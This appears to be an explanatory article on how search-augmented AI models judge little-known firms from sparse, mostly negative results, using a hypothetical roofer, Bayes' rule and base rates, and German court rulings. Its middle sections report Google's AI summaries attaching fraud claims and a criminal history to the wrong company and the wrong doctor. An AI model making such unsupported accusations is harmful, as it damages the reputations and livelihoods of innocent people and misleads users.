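# How AI Models Judge Little-Known People and Firms from Sparse, Mostly Negative Search Results

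## What it means to judge a little-known person or firm from search results

AI models that can search the web will answer questions about almost any person or business, including those hardly anyone has written about. The model usually has no prior information about these names, so it bases its answer on the few pages its search returns, which are sometimes all unfavourable.

In a hypothetical case, a homeowner asks a model whether a roofing firm with a handful of employees is trustworthy. The search returns three pages. One is a directory entry with an address, a telephone number and opening hours. The other two each carry a complaint accusing the firm of fraud, saying it took a deposit and never did the work. The search finds no praise from customers and no reply from the owner.

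### From the question to the written answer

Developers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search step fetches documents, and the system places them in the model's input before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) used the name for a system that joined a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia. The paper called what the generator had stored during training its parametric memory, and the index its non-parametric memory. The model's parametric memory holds almost nothing about the roofing firm.

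The process begins with a query, which is seldom the homeowner's own sentence. *RAGSmith* (2025), a study of how to assemble RAG systems, describes rewriting and expanding the question as normal practice. In the search function documented in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model decides whether a search is needed and then writes the query itself, so that a question about Claude Shannon's birth becomes "claude shannon birth date". Google's AI Mode splits one request into many related searches, according to PPC Land's *AI Mode*. The homeowner's question might therefore become a search for the firm's name alone, or for the name plus "reviews" or "scam". Some systems have a model draft a made-up answer and then look for text that resembles it. A made-up answer about a dishonest roofer will presumably match different pages from one about an honest roofer.

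Retrieval comes next. The system holds an index of documents, often in short passages; Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One network turns each passage $z$ into a list of numbers $\mathbf{d}(z)$, another turns the query $x$ into a list $\mathbf{q}(x)$, and the retriever scores the passage by how well the two lists match:

$$p(z|x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

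The retriever keeps the $k$ highest-scoring passages, where $k$ is a small number such as five or ten. Web search engines also use other signals, but no ranking method can return a page that is not in the index.

This kind of match only roughly indicates relevance, so many systems add a ranking step in which a slower model reads the query together with each candidate and scores it again (*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*, 2025). One common design, which *Embedding-Based Context-Aware Reranker* (2025) calls pointwise, scores each passage independently. A pointwise score therefore cannot reflect whether two passages repeat each other or whether all of them lean the same way. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that two-stage retrieval aims for more relevant content without constraining which side that content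 takes.

Then the system selects the passages that the model will see. It usually takes the top few from the ranking, though *From Ranking to Selection* (2025) proposes training a model to pick the smallest set that suffices for an answer. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write code that filters the results before they reach its input. This step discards a great deal for a famous company but has hardly anything to discard for the roofing firm, although a strict filter could well drop the directory entry, which has no bearing on honesty, and leave only the two complaints. The remaining passages are the evidence set. Each result in Anthropic's tool includes an address, a title, the age of the page and its content, but none of these fields records how much else exists about the firm or how much of it the search could have reached.

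Finally the model writes. In one version of the 2020 design, the probability of an answer $y$ was a weighted sum over the retrieved documents:

$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z|x)\, p(y|x,z)$$

The factor $p(y|x,z)$ is the probability that the generator writes $y$ when given document $z$. The weight $p(z|x)$ is the retriever's match score. No term represents whether the document is true, or how fairly it reflects what one could learn about the firm. Current chat models typically read all the passages together as one long input, which removes the explicit weights but doesn't add the missing terms. Any assessment of truth or fairness therefore has to come from the model's own judgement as it writes.

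That judgement draws on prior knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training rather than from the search results. This knowledge includes nothing about this particular firm, or perhaps partial information about another business with a similar name. It includes much more about roofing firms in general, such as how deposits work, what disputes between builders and customers look like, what sort of person posts on a complaints site, and possibly how common fraud is in the trade. It also includes how loosely an angry customer may use the word "fraud" compared with a prosecutor. So at the last step, the model can add mostly general knowledge about firms of this kind.

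### Low-salience entities and one-sided evidence sets

The roofing firm is a low-salience entity, meaning a person or organisation about which little has appeared in print or online and about which the model learned little or nothing in training. Researchers more often call these "long-tail entities". *TailNLG* (2026), a benchmark for turning stored facts about such entities into text, notes that the term has no agreed definition. The benchmark treats an entity as long-tail if its database record has fewer claims than a set cut-off and it has a Wikipedia page in only one of three languages. The Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel falls below the cut-off, unlike London and Google. Most small roofing firms have no Wikipedia page in any language, so they are more obscure than the entities in the benchmark.

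The two halves of the definition tend to go together. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier work finding that models are more accurate about facts that more training documents support. The paper adds that retrievers also do worse with rare names, so a search does not necessarily fill in what training left out. But low salience does not imply low local standing, since every homeowner within ten miles may know the firm.

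An evidence set is one-sided when all or nearly all the material relevant to the question points the same way. The homeowner's three pages qualify because the directory entry is relevant to whether the firm exists, not to whether it is honest. One-sided evidence is easy to confuse with other conditions that call for different remedies.

A set of search results can be one-sided without being false. Both complaints may be accurate, but the set is still one-sided if forty satisfied customers never wrote anything. Falsehood is a separate problem, and it can lose a firm customers. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) describes how clients of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor, cancelled after Google searches returned a claim that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit had ever existed. A fact-checker could have caught that error,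 but would find nothing to correct in two true complaints. Checking whether the answer sticks to its sources would not help either, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, an answer can faithfully restate a one-sided context and still score well on such a check.

If the search had also returned a page on which a customer praised the firm's work, the results would conflict, and the model would have a visible disagreement to weigh. With only these three pages, it has to infer from outside knowledge that another side might exist.

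One-sided evidence is most easily confused with sparse evidence, because search results about a little-known person or firm tend to be both. Reports from three randomly chosen customers of a firm might mislead by chance, though a larger random sample would correct that. But if only aggrieved customers write, thirty pages will be as lopsided as three, and collecting more pages makes the answer look better supported without making it more representative.

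Yang and colleagues study controversial issues, where both sides have genuine arguments and it makes sense to want them in balance. Balance is harder to justify for the roofing firm. Whether it took the deposits dishonestly is a question of fact, and if it did, adding a page of praise for symmetry would mislead the homeowner. But a one-sided set of results looks much the same whether the firm is a fraud or was merely unlucky in who wrote about it. Yang and colleagues also observe that an instruction in the prompt cannot add material for the missing side. It might still make the model more careful about what it infers.

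### Base rates, likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

Probability theory has a compact way to express how far a finding should move an opinion. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is then a single multiplication:

**prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds**

The prior odds are the odds that the hypothesis is true before considering the finding, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true as it is if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds. When nothing specific is known yet about the person or firm, the natural source for the prior odds is the base rate, which is how common the trait is in their group.

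The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the rule with American mortality figures. Of some 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died that year. The base rate is a little under 0.9 per cent, or odds of roughly 1 to 114. If a person chosen at random from this population is found to have been at least 75 years old, the odds of death rise. About 57 per cent of those who died were that old, against 5.6 per cent of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of roughly 1 to 11, or a probability of 8.2 per cent. The person's age is strong evidence of death, but the person most probably survived. The base-rate fallacy is mistaking the strength of the new evidence for the strength of the whole case.

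For the roofing firm, the hypothesis might be that it defrauds its customers, and the prior odds would come from the rate of fraud among comparable firms. The finding should be worded as "this search returned these three pages" rather than "customers complained of fraud", because the model has learned only what the search returned. The likelihood ratio should compare how probable that result is for a fraudulent firm and for an honest one. Both probabilities depend on the selection process, meaning everything that governs which facts reach the model, from a customer's choice to post a complaint to the last filter. The ratio is close to 1 if searches on honest roofers often look like this one, and large if they almost never do. In the first case, the pages should barely change the homeowner's estimate, however damning they are to read. The homeowner can't tell from the three pages which case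 applies.

### Reporting, estimating and advising

A model asked "Is this firm trustworthy?" can do three things in its answer. It can report what the pages contain, for example that two complaints allege the firm kept a deposit without doing the work. A reader can check that report against the pages, and it is accurate even if the allegation is false. The model can also estimate whether the allegation is true, which requires a base rate and a likelihood ratio, and therefore a lot of information that isn't in the pages. Whether the firm regularly cheats customers needs a separate estimate, since it may have cheated only one. Finally, the model can advise the homeowner, which depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be.

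Precautions can be good advice even when it is very uncertain whether a firm is dishonest. Asking a roofer for proof of insurance, or refusing to pay a large deposit in advance, is little trouble for the homeowner and makes sense even if fraud is unlikely. Choosing another roofer may be little trouble too, but an honest firm then loses the job, and it may lose many more if everyone who asks gets the same answer. So an AI model should not treat "you could take these precautions" and "this firm is probably dishonest" as interchangeable, although a hurried reader may take the precautions as confirmation of the charge.

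A German case shows all three jobs in a single answer. In LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court ruled on the AI summaries that Google showed for searches combining a publisher's name with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), a word Google's own autocomplete had suggested. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, one summary opened with "Yes" and said the publisher "is known for dubious business practices". The summaries then listed typical features of the supposed scam and ended with recommendations for the user. The verdict was an estimate presented as a report, and the recommendations assumed it was true.

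The summaries were also wrong about their sources. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the disreputable companies whose conduct the summaries described, and the first article cited did not mention the publishers at all. This was entity conflation, attributing facts about one firm to another, so the case concerns a false answer rather than a one-sided set of search results. One of Google's defences is still relevant to the roofing firm. Google pointed to negative reviews on rating portals, but the court replied that these concerned poor service and the handling of orders, so they did not support the summary's claim that the publisher lured people into subscriptions without their knowledge. The ruling was not final when Connor (2026) reported it in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, and Google said it would appeal.

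As far as the homeowner can tell, nobody has invented anything about the roofing firm, so the difficulty is how to interpret pages that may well be true. Why would a search turn up two complaints and no praise if most customers were content? How many complaints does an honest roofer receive, and how much should two of them change the judgment of someone who starts from the base rate? If a search for lawsuits or a revoked licence finds nothing, does that count in the firm's favour? Other questions are whether models rely more on retrieved text when a name is unfamiliar, how much their conclusions change with the mix of documents, and whether their stated confidence matches how often they are right. It is also unclear how a tester could distinguish a model that allows for what it has not seen from one that hedges everything.

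## Why search results about a little-known name are few and often negative

The homeowner's three pages are what remained after a selection process in which hardly anyone tried to describe the roofing firm fairly. Each step can remove material, and some steps remove favourable material more readily than unfavourable material.

### What people write down

A customer who paid for a sound roof and got one has little reason to write about it. A customer who has lost a deposit has a grievance, may want to warn others, and may hope that public embarrassment will bring the money back. Official records also lean negative. A court opens a file when somebody sues or a prosecutor brings a charge, and a regulator publishes a notice when it punishes a firm. The licensing office may list the firm as registered, but it doesn't report the jobs the firm has completed.

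Some people also make money from publishing warnings. In the Munich case about the publisher and the word "Betrugsmasche", the first page Google's AI summaries cited was a law firm's article with a title beginning "Vorsicht vor" ("Beware of"). Law firms publish such articles partly to attract clients, and they have little to gain from writing about a company that treats its customers decently. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a German lawyer's account of a later ruling, ends with advice for people whom an AI search has misdescribed and an invitation to call the firm. This practice is not improper, and the warnings may well be accurate.

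The Munich case also suggests how easily complaints turn up when somebody looks for them. In its defence, Google cited bad reviews from rating portals, which according to LG München I included accounts of subscriptions that customers had paid for and never received. Google also cited forum threads about late deliveries, unjustified payment reminders and trouble with customer service. The publisher sells the output of twelve imprints through an online shop, so it presumably has many customers, and any business of that size will have some angry ones. Google's lawyers had every reason to pick the worst complaints. The judgment contains no figure for satisfied customers, and a count of complaints means little without at least a rough estimate of that number.

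The tendency toward negative results has large exceptions. Ratings on the big consumer platforms usually lean positive, because people buy what they expect to like, sellers prompt buyers for reviews, and some sellers pay for fake praise. Even in the Munich case, Google argued that the portals "also" showed a series of negative reviews, which implies that they showed other kinds. Almost any firm with a website also praises itself there. A search for a hotel or a popular restaurant will therefore often return favorable pages.

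The roofing firm, by contrast, probably has few reviews. Suppose it does a few dozen jobs a year. Its customers buy a roof once in several decades, and no booking platform emails them to ask for a rating. The owner gets his work by word of mouth and has never needed a website. If he had one, its testimonials would reveal little about his honesty, because a dishonest roofer would post much the same ones. So "few and often negative" fits names that neither publish much about themselves nor collect reviews. Even for these names, "often" is inferred from people's incentives, not measured.

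### What the index holds

Praise also appears in search results only if it is posted where a search engine can read it. People recommend local tradesmen in conversation, in neighbourhood chat groups and on closed social-media pages, most of which public search engines don't index. People complain in those places too, but a customer who wants to warn strangers has a reason to post on a public site and name the firm.

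Corrections can be harder to find than accusations, for example when German legal texts leave out names. The published text of the Munich judgment blanks out most of the company names, though a few have slipped through. Pfitzer likewise leaves out the name of a doctor whom Google's AI had confused with a convicted man. Anonymity protects people, and the doctor may not want his name near the other man's conviction even in a denial. But it also means that a search for a name can return the accusation and miss the ruling against it. In the publisher's case, the trade press, specifically PPC Land, printed the names. A roofer who won a dispute in a local court would be unlikely to get an article.

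### What the query asks for

The people who saw the Munich summaries had in effect asked Google whether the publisher was running a scam, with help from its autocomplete suggestions. LG München I cites a 2013 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which explained that a program produces such suggestions by processing users' queries and linking terms. A suggestion can therefore reflect other people's suspicions even if nobody has published anything to support them. Some users who had no such suspicion will select the word when they see it, and their searches presumably add to the data behind later suggestions.

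Adding a word like "scam" or "fraud" to a search for a firm's name also favours complaints, whether or not they are true, because unhappy customers may well use such words and happy ones almost never do.

A model that writes its own search queries can bias the results even if the user does nothing to slant them. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) measured this effect in HerO, a system for checking public claims that uses a model to invent fact-checking passages about a claim and then searches with them. They ran HerO on 500 claims with a small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They told the model to write passages supporting each claim in one run, refuting it in another, and giving a balanced account in a third. They kept every later stage the same.

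Bakke and Heggelund compared the retrieved documents by Jaccard similarity, the number of documents two lists share divided by the number of distinct documents in the two lists combined. Similarity was lowest between the supporting and refuting runs, at 0.42, and highest between the refuting and balanced runs, at 0.56. This means that between 44 and 58 per cent of the combined documents appeared in only one list, which Bakke and Heggelund summarise as about half the evidence being unique to each perspective. The unique share of any single list is somewhat lower. If two lists of equal length have a similarity of 0.42, about 41 per cent of the documents in each are absent from the other.

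They think the supporting run stood out partly because the model sometimes refused to argue in favour. It refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims when asked for support, but for only 2 when asked for a refutation. For example, it declined to support the claim that 5G causes Covid-19. Such refusals could help or hurt a firm's reputation. A cautious model might refuse to argue that a named roofer cheats his customers, which would tilt the search in his favour, but it might as easily refuse to argue that he is honest.

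The verdicts hardly changed despite the different evidence. The supporting prompts raised the share of claims labelled "supported" by 4 percentage points and lowered the share labelled "refuted" by the same amount. The other prompts changed no label's share by more than 0.8 points. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the checking step may have picked out a few decisive documents, or that the different documents conveyed much the same thing. Whether the model had documents mattered far more than which documents it had. Without retrieval, the model chose "not enough evidence" for 47 per cent of the claims, compared with 2.4 per cent for the standard system with retrieval.

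That stability is evidence against the idea that a loaded query determines the answer, but it applies only partly to the roofing firm. Fact-checkers had already examined the public claims used in the test, so several different queries could find good evidence. Nobody has investigated the roofing firm, and a better query cannot find a page that no one wrote. When a search has only three pages to return, a query that misses one of them also loses a third of the evidence.

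### What the retriever overlooks

A neutral query can still miss a relevant page that is in the index. *With Argus Eyes* gives a way to measure how often this happens to a given entity. Its experiment began with a random sample of seven million entries from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, and kept those with an English Wikipedia page. The queries came from related entries. For example, a query built on the page about Romanesque architecture should retrieve a particular St Martin's church in that style. A retriever then ranked the church alongside 799 entries that had no direct link to the query.

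The retrieval probability score of an entity $x$ is the share of its related queries for which it reaches the top $k$ places:

$$\mathrm{RPS}_k(x) \approx \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_x|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_x} \mathrm{Hit}_k(x,t)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_x$ is the set of related entries used as queries, and $\mathrm{Hit}_k(x,t)$ is 1 if $x$ appears in the top $k$ for query $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0.2 means the retriever finds the entity for one related query in five.

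With $k$ set at 50, a retriever called Contriever averaged about 0.11. A random ordering of the pool would score 50/800, or about 0.06, so Contriever did less than twice as well as chance. Other retrievers did considerably better, but all of them persistently missed some entities. A simple statistical model could predict an entity's score from its embedding, the list of numbers the retriever uses to represent it, and the predictions correlated with the measured scores at roughly 0.65 to 0.8. Low-scoring entities will tend to be missed across many different queries, so rewording a query may not help much.

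The proposed fix is to find the entities at risk and add background about them to the indexed documents. This improved the ranking of relevant documents on three test collections by an average of 3.4 points on a standard measure of the top five results. But the background came from the first paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, and the roofing firm has no Wikipedia page.

How much of this applies to small firms is uncertain. Every entity in the experiment was well known enough to appear in Wikipedia, and the experiment sampled them at random without comparing famous names with obscure ones. It is therefore good evidence that blind spots exist, but weaker evidence that a roofer is especially likely to fall into one. The queries also described topics, whereas the homeowner has a name to search for. Plain word matching works well for a rare name if the page spells it out. The favourable pages most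 likely to be missed are probably those that don't name the firm, such as a parish newsletter thanking "the two brothers who mended the chapel roof".

### When the pages concern somebody else

When there are few pages about a firm, search results can include pages about other firms instead. Pages about a famous company crowd out those about its namesakes, but for a little-known company, the closest match in the index may be a page about another business in a similar trade. This is especially likely if the query contains a word like "scam" that the innocent company's own pages lack. This could explain the entity conflation in the Munich case, although the court did not investigate the technical cause.

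The two summaries in dispute appeared on 20 and 26 January 2026. According to a sworn statement that Google did not effectively rebut, the publisher had no connection to the disreputable companies named in them. The second summary also contained a claim that the publisher invoiced people for "business entries" and "Premium Gold packages" after telephone calls that never took place. The court concluded that this claim evidently came from the law firm's "Beware of" article, which was about a different company. The article's warning may have been sound, but Google's system made it false by attaching it to the publisher's name.

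The publisher and its subsidiary complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used and pointed them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still returned much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Before the case was decided, the search began to return different summaries, including a warning not to confuse the publisher with the "dubious" company mentioned in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning and argued that the danger had passed. The court disagreed because nothing reliably prevented the old statements from coming back.

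Google's main legal argument was that a search engine only helps users find other people's pages, so it is liable only after being told of an obvious violation. LG München I held that the summaries were Google's own statements because they answered the query with their own wording and headings and, most importantly for the court, made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have caught these claims by comparing the summary with the pages, without contacting their writers. The court also reasoned that the publishers would lack protection if Google were not liable, since they could hardly sue the people who wrote the linked pages for claims those people never made.

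Google argued that users know to check the links. The court replied that the summary was complete and understandable on its own, so users had no particular reason to check, and that the feature would be much less useful if they had to verify every link.

Another part of the judgment is closer to the roofer's situation. Some of the contested statements resembled real reviews of the publisher, such as complaints that it failed to provide digital content customers had paid for. The court held that reviews by unknown users were not enough to establish such statements. Rating portals don't verify posts unless someone reports a violation, and Google had not shown that it or its AI had examined the claims at all. Because the statements could damage the publisher's reputation, Google had the burden of supporting them and failed to meet it.

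The court therefore treated the statements as untrue for the purposes of the case, but it did not find that every dissatisfied reviewer was wrong. On this reasoning, a model could safely report the two complaints about the roofer as accusations, but not as fact.

The court was stricter with Google than German law usually is with people who voice harsh opinions. It classed the sentence about the publisher being known for dubious business practices as an opinion. The law normally protects even poorly founded opinions, but the court did not protect this one because it rested mainly on the false link to other companies. The judges also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had generated the opinion, which therefore did not express any person's conviction.

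The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. It refused to ban the statement that they worked with a certain debt-collection company, because the statement was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the publishers had not shown it to be untrue. It also refused to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means, because neither summary contained that claim and the court would not prohibit an opinion that readers might form for themselves. This second refusal suggests a limit to what such rulings can do about one-sided evidence, since the homeowner could read an accurate summary of two complaints and form their own opinion that the roofer is a crook.

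The judgment grants only interim relief, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The case was on appeal by 15 June, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and a higher court may take a different view. The Regional Court in Aachen nevertheless relied on the Munich reasoning when it issued an interim order against Google on 24 September.

In Pfitzer's account, the Aachen case began with a similar query. A doctor had left his post as a professor and head physician at a university hospital in the summer, and a colleague told him about the results of a search for his name together with "Freistellung" (release from duties). Google's AI Mode had returned a detailed account of a release, a criminal conviction and several employment cases, all of which concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act, even after a lawyer's letter.

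The Aachen judges remarked that if Google had simply put the doctor's objections to its own AI, the AI would have concluded that the statements were false. That may be right when the sources clearly describe another man. But the method is risky in general, because a model that accepts any firm denial would clear guilty people as well as innocent ones. The check is useful insofar as the model rereads the sources to see whom they describe.

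Other German decisions show that courts don't always treat an AI summary as the search company's own statement or uphold every complaint about one. In a trademark case on 1 June, the Regional Court Berlin II considered AI texts that pointed users to cheap imitations of branded perfumes. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court found that Google was not itself using the brands, because the texts merely reflected the search results and linked to a source for each statement. PPC Land notes that a Frankfurt court had earlier accepted that a false AI summary could be unlawful, but dismissed the claim because the summary in that case was not false.

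Wolf River Electric, the American solar contractor that lost clients over a lawsuit that never existed, has sued Google for defamation. As in the Munich case, an AI summary attached a damaging legal history to the wrong company. The contractor alleges the extent of its loss and has to prove that the summary caused the cancellations. An American company seeking damages for defamation normally also has to show fault, whereas the German publishers asked only for an order that Google stop, under rules that do not require fault.

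## Base rates and how far a few complaints should change a judgment

The homeowner can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to worry, but it needs a base rate and a likelihood ratio. Nobody seems to have measured either for small roofers, so the figures here are assumptions that show how the calculation works.

Say that 2 per cent of such firms defraud their customers. A plain search for the firm's name finds at least one fraud complaint for 60 per cent of the fraudulent firms and 6 per cent of the honest ones. (Honest firms collect such complaints when a job overruns, when a customer misreads a contract, or when the page is really about a namesake.) For the moment, count the homeowner's two complaint pages as one finding: the search turned up a fraud complaint. The prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, and the likelihood ratio is 10:

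$$\frac{1}{49} \times \frac{0.60}{0.06} = \frac{10}{49}$$

Odds of 10 to 49 are a probability of 10/59, or about 17 per cent.

Counting firms gives the same result. Out of 10,000 small roofers, 200 are fraudulent, and the search finds a complaint about 120 of them. It also finds a complaint about 588 of the 9,800 honest firms. In total, 708 firms have a complaint, and 120 of those are fraudulent. A complaint therefore raises the probability of fraud more than eightfold, but about five out of six firms with a complaint are honest.

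### The same page, found by a different query

If "scam" is added to the query and nothing else changes, the search reaches old forum threads and loosely matching pages, and it finds a complaint for 90 per cent of the fraudulent firms and 45 per cent of the honest ones. The likelihood ratio drops to 2 and the posterior probability of fraud to just under 4 per cent, even if the homeowner sees exactly the same complaint as before.

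This is easy to get wrong because the second search catches more frauds, 90 per cent instead of 60, which sounds like stronger evidence. It is weaker because the search also pulls in so many more honest firms. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, describes the mistake as a second kind of base-rate neglect. Written out for probabilities, Bayes' rule is

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{complaint}) = \frac{P(\text{complaint} \mid \text{fraud})\, P(\text{fraud})}{P(\text{complaint})}$$

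The classical error is to ignore $P(\text{fraud})$, but people can also forget to divide by $P(\text{complaint})$, which is how often a search for any roofer, fraudulent or not, finds a complaint. In the example, this is about 7 per cent for the plain search and 46 per cent when the search includes "scam". Experiments since about 1980 have found that people rate a common cue as a better predictor than a rare one even when the two predict equally well. Shavit's proposal that experimenters can measure the two errors separately has not yet been tested.

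A homeowner learns more by running both searches. Suppose the "scam" search also finds everything the plain search finds, and this firm's complaint appears only in the "scam" search. This happens to 30 per cent of fraudulent firms (90 minus 60) and 39 per cent of honest ones (45 minus 6). The ratio of these rates is about 0.8, so the probability of fraud falls slightly below the initial 2 per cent.

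In general, the likelihood must account for how the evidence reached the reader as well as its content. The homeowner could roughly estimate how often her query finds complaints by running it on twenty other local roofers. If it finds complaints about nine of them, the one she found is only weak evidence against this roofer.

### Two pages, one complaint

The homeowner has two complaint pages. If each has a likelihood ratio of 10 and the two are independent, the ratios multiply to 100, the posterior odds become 100 to 49, and the probability of fraud is about 67 per cent. If the second page is instead a complaints site that copied its text from the first, a review site, and such sites copy complaints about honest and fraudulent firms equally often, the second page has a ratio of 1 and the probability of fraud stays at about 17 per cent. Treating the copy as independent evidence would wrongly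 raise the estimate to 67 per cent.

A copy of a complaint sometimes adds a little evidence. If a local newspaper phoned other customers before repeating the story, its report would count for something, because the newspaper would be less likely to repeat a false complaint than a true one.

Complaints from two separate customers are not fully independent either. Whatever led to an honest firm's first complaint, such as a rude foreman or a disreputable namesake, makes a second more likely. Suppose that, among firms with one complaint, the search finds another customer's complaint for half of the frauds and a fifth of the honest firms. The second complaint then has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and the two together bring the probability of fraud to about 34 per cent. The number of people who complained therefore matters a great deal, and the number of pages is a poor guide to it.

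*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the number of records a search returns (presentation multiplicity) from the number of distinct origins behind them (epistemic multiplicity). The number of origins depends on the claim. Two pages about a firm might share one source for a lost deposit while each reports its own observations of the firm's workmanship.

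Copying is common, at least in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a near-duplicate detector over 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9 per cent of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28 per cent of the collection and many articles' near-copies were missing from it. When three language models reworded 200 articles each, the detector caught none of the rewrites. No comparable figure exists for complaint sites, but a complaint paraphrased by an AI would presumably pass for a new one.

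### Which firms to count

The 2 per cent figure depends on which firms we count as "such firms", a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. The roofer is a local business, a roofing firm, and a firm about which a search finds a fraud complaint, and each of these classes has its own rate of fraud.

Suppose only 0.5 per cent of all local businesses defraud customers. Multiplying those odds by 10 gives a posterior of about 5 per cent instead of 17. The lower figure ignores the homeowner's knowledge that the firm fixes roofs, which in this example multiplies the odds of fraud by about four. The likelihoods must also be specific to roofers, because customers presumably accuse honest roofers of fraud more often than they accuse honest bakers, since a roof costs thousands and the customer pays part of it in advance.

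Among firms with a complaint, 17 per cent are fraudulent. That rate already reflects the complaint, so anyone who starts from it and then multiplies the odds by 10 "for the complaint" counts the same complaint twice and arrives at 67 per cent. The copied-page case gives the same figure because it involves the same mistake.

A reference class can also be too narrow. There may be only forty small roofers in this county with no website, so one known fraud makes the rate 2.5 per cent and the discovery of another doubles it. Narrowing the class makes its members more like this firm but leaves fewer cases from which to estimate a rate, and competent people will weigh that tradeoff differently. They will also disagree about what counts as fraud, since convictions miss most of it and complaints include a lot that isn't fraud. If one careful analyst settles on a base rate of 1 per cent and another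 on 4, the same complaint raises their estimates to about 9 and 29 per cent. Neither has made an error, and reporting a single figure without its reference class would hide the disagreement.

### Is it fair to the roofer?

An honest roofer could object to being judged by a base rate at all. He has cheated nobody and has no control over other roofers, yet the 2 per cent rate for roofers would apply to him however he behaved.

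One reply is that leaving out the base rate would hurt him. A reader who ignores it and starts from even odds is in effect assuming that half of all roofers are crooks, and the complaint then raises the probability to 10/11, or 91 per cent. The base rate protects him because most roofers are honest. Judging him "only on the evidence" would still rely on group statistics, because the weight a complaint deserves depends on how often honest and dishonest firms each attract one.

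That reply works less well when the trait is common in the group, or when people don't choose to belong to the group, as with an ethnicity rather than a trade like roofing. The recorded rate may also be wrong. If inspectors visit firms in one district more often, they will find more fraud there even if it is no more common than elsewhere, so using the figure would be inaccurate as well as unfair.

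It also matters what the reader does with the estimate. Asking every roofer for proof of insurance treats them all alike, but calling this one a fraud because of a 17 per cent probability singles it out. Courts are reluctant to find against a person on statistics alone for much the same reason. The objection still partly holds, because if a model warns homeowners away from every firm with a complaint, 588 honest firms lose work along with the 120 frauds, and nothing the honest owners did distinguishes them from the others.

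Models may use group statistics themselves but give low ratings to a person's statement that relies on them. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, on problems that Cao and colleagues had given to people in 2019. Each model used the fact that most pilots are men to estimate whether a man or a woman was the pilot rather than the flight attendant. Later in the same session, it read a statement by "Person X" that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had done the same. It rated the statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People gave median ratings of 3 to 4, while GPT-4o's median was 2 on every item and Claude's was 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models had just reasoned from base rates themselves.

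The charge is weaker than it looks. In an earlier part of the study, the models said in at least 99 per cent of trials that no nurse performs surgery. If that is so, anyone who has performed surgery is a doctor, man or woman, and Person X is wrong. Evidence that strong makes the base rate irrelevant. A complaint about a roofer is much weaker evidence, and the study did not ask about trades with a reputation for cheating, so its results don't show whether a model would hold back a relevant base rate out of politeness.

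### How people treat selected evidence

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people allow for evidence that a known rule has kept from them. At a laboratory in Bonn, a computer drew each of six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one of the six and guessed whether the average of them all was above or below 100. A computerised source then showed them more of the numbers, favouring those that agreed with their guess. Someone who had guessed "above" saw every remaining number above 100, and saw a lower one only if needed to bring the total shown to three. Participants then estimated the average, and earned more for closer estimates.

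All the participants knew the rule that determined which numbers were hidden and had passed a quiz on it, so correcting for the missing numbers was not hard. After a guess of "above", any missing number had to be 50, 70 or 90, which makes 70 on average. In one task, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers missing. Counting each missing number as 70 gives an estimate of 110, while averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The 74 participants who had numbers hidden from them gave a median answer of 120. A control group of 38 also saw a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number, which gave them the same information without the need to infer anything, and their median answer was 110.

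Enke put every answer on a scale $\chi$, where 0 is the correct estimate $b_B$ and 1 is the plain average of what is visible, $b_N$:

$$b = (1-\chi)\, b_B + \chi\, b_N$$

With selection, the mean was 0.49, about halfway between no correction and the full correction. But 87 per cent of the participants who followed a stable method made either the full correction or none. Feedback after earlier rounds did not help.

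Many of the others went wrong mainly because they never thought of the missing numbers, not because the correction was too hard. Enke ran a version without slanted selection, in which people saw four of eight numbers picked at random and only had to remember that the rest averaged 100. Many still averaged the four they saw. In another version, a line on the screen reminded people to pay attention to the numbers they had not been shown. Median neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30, though some people still got it wrong after the reminder.

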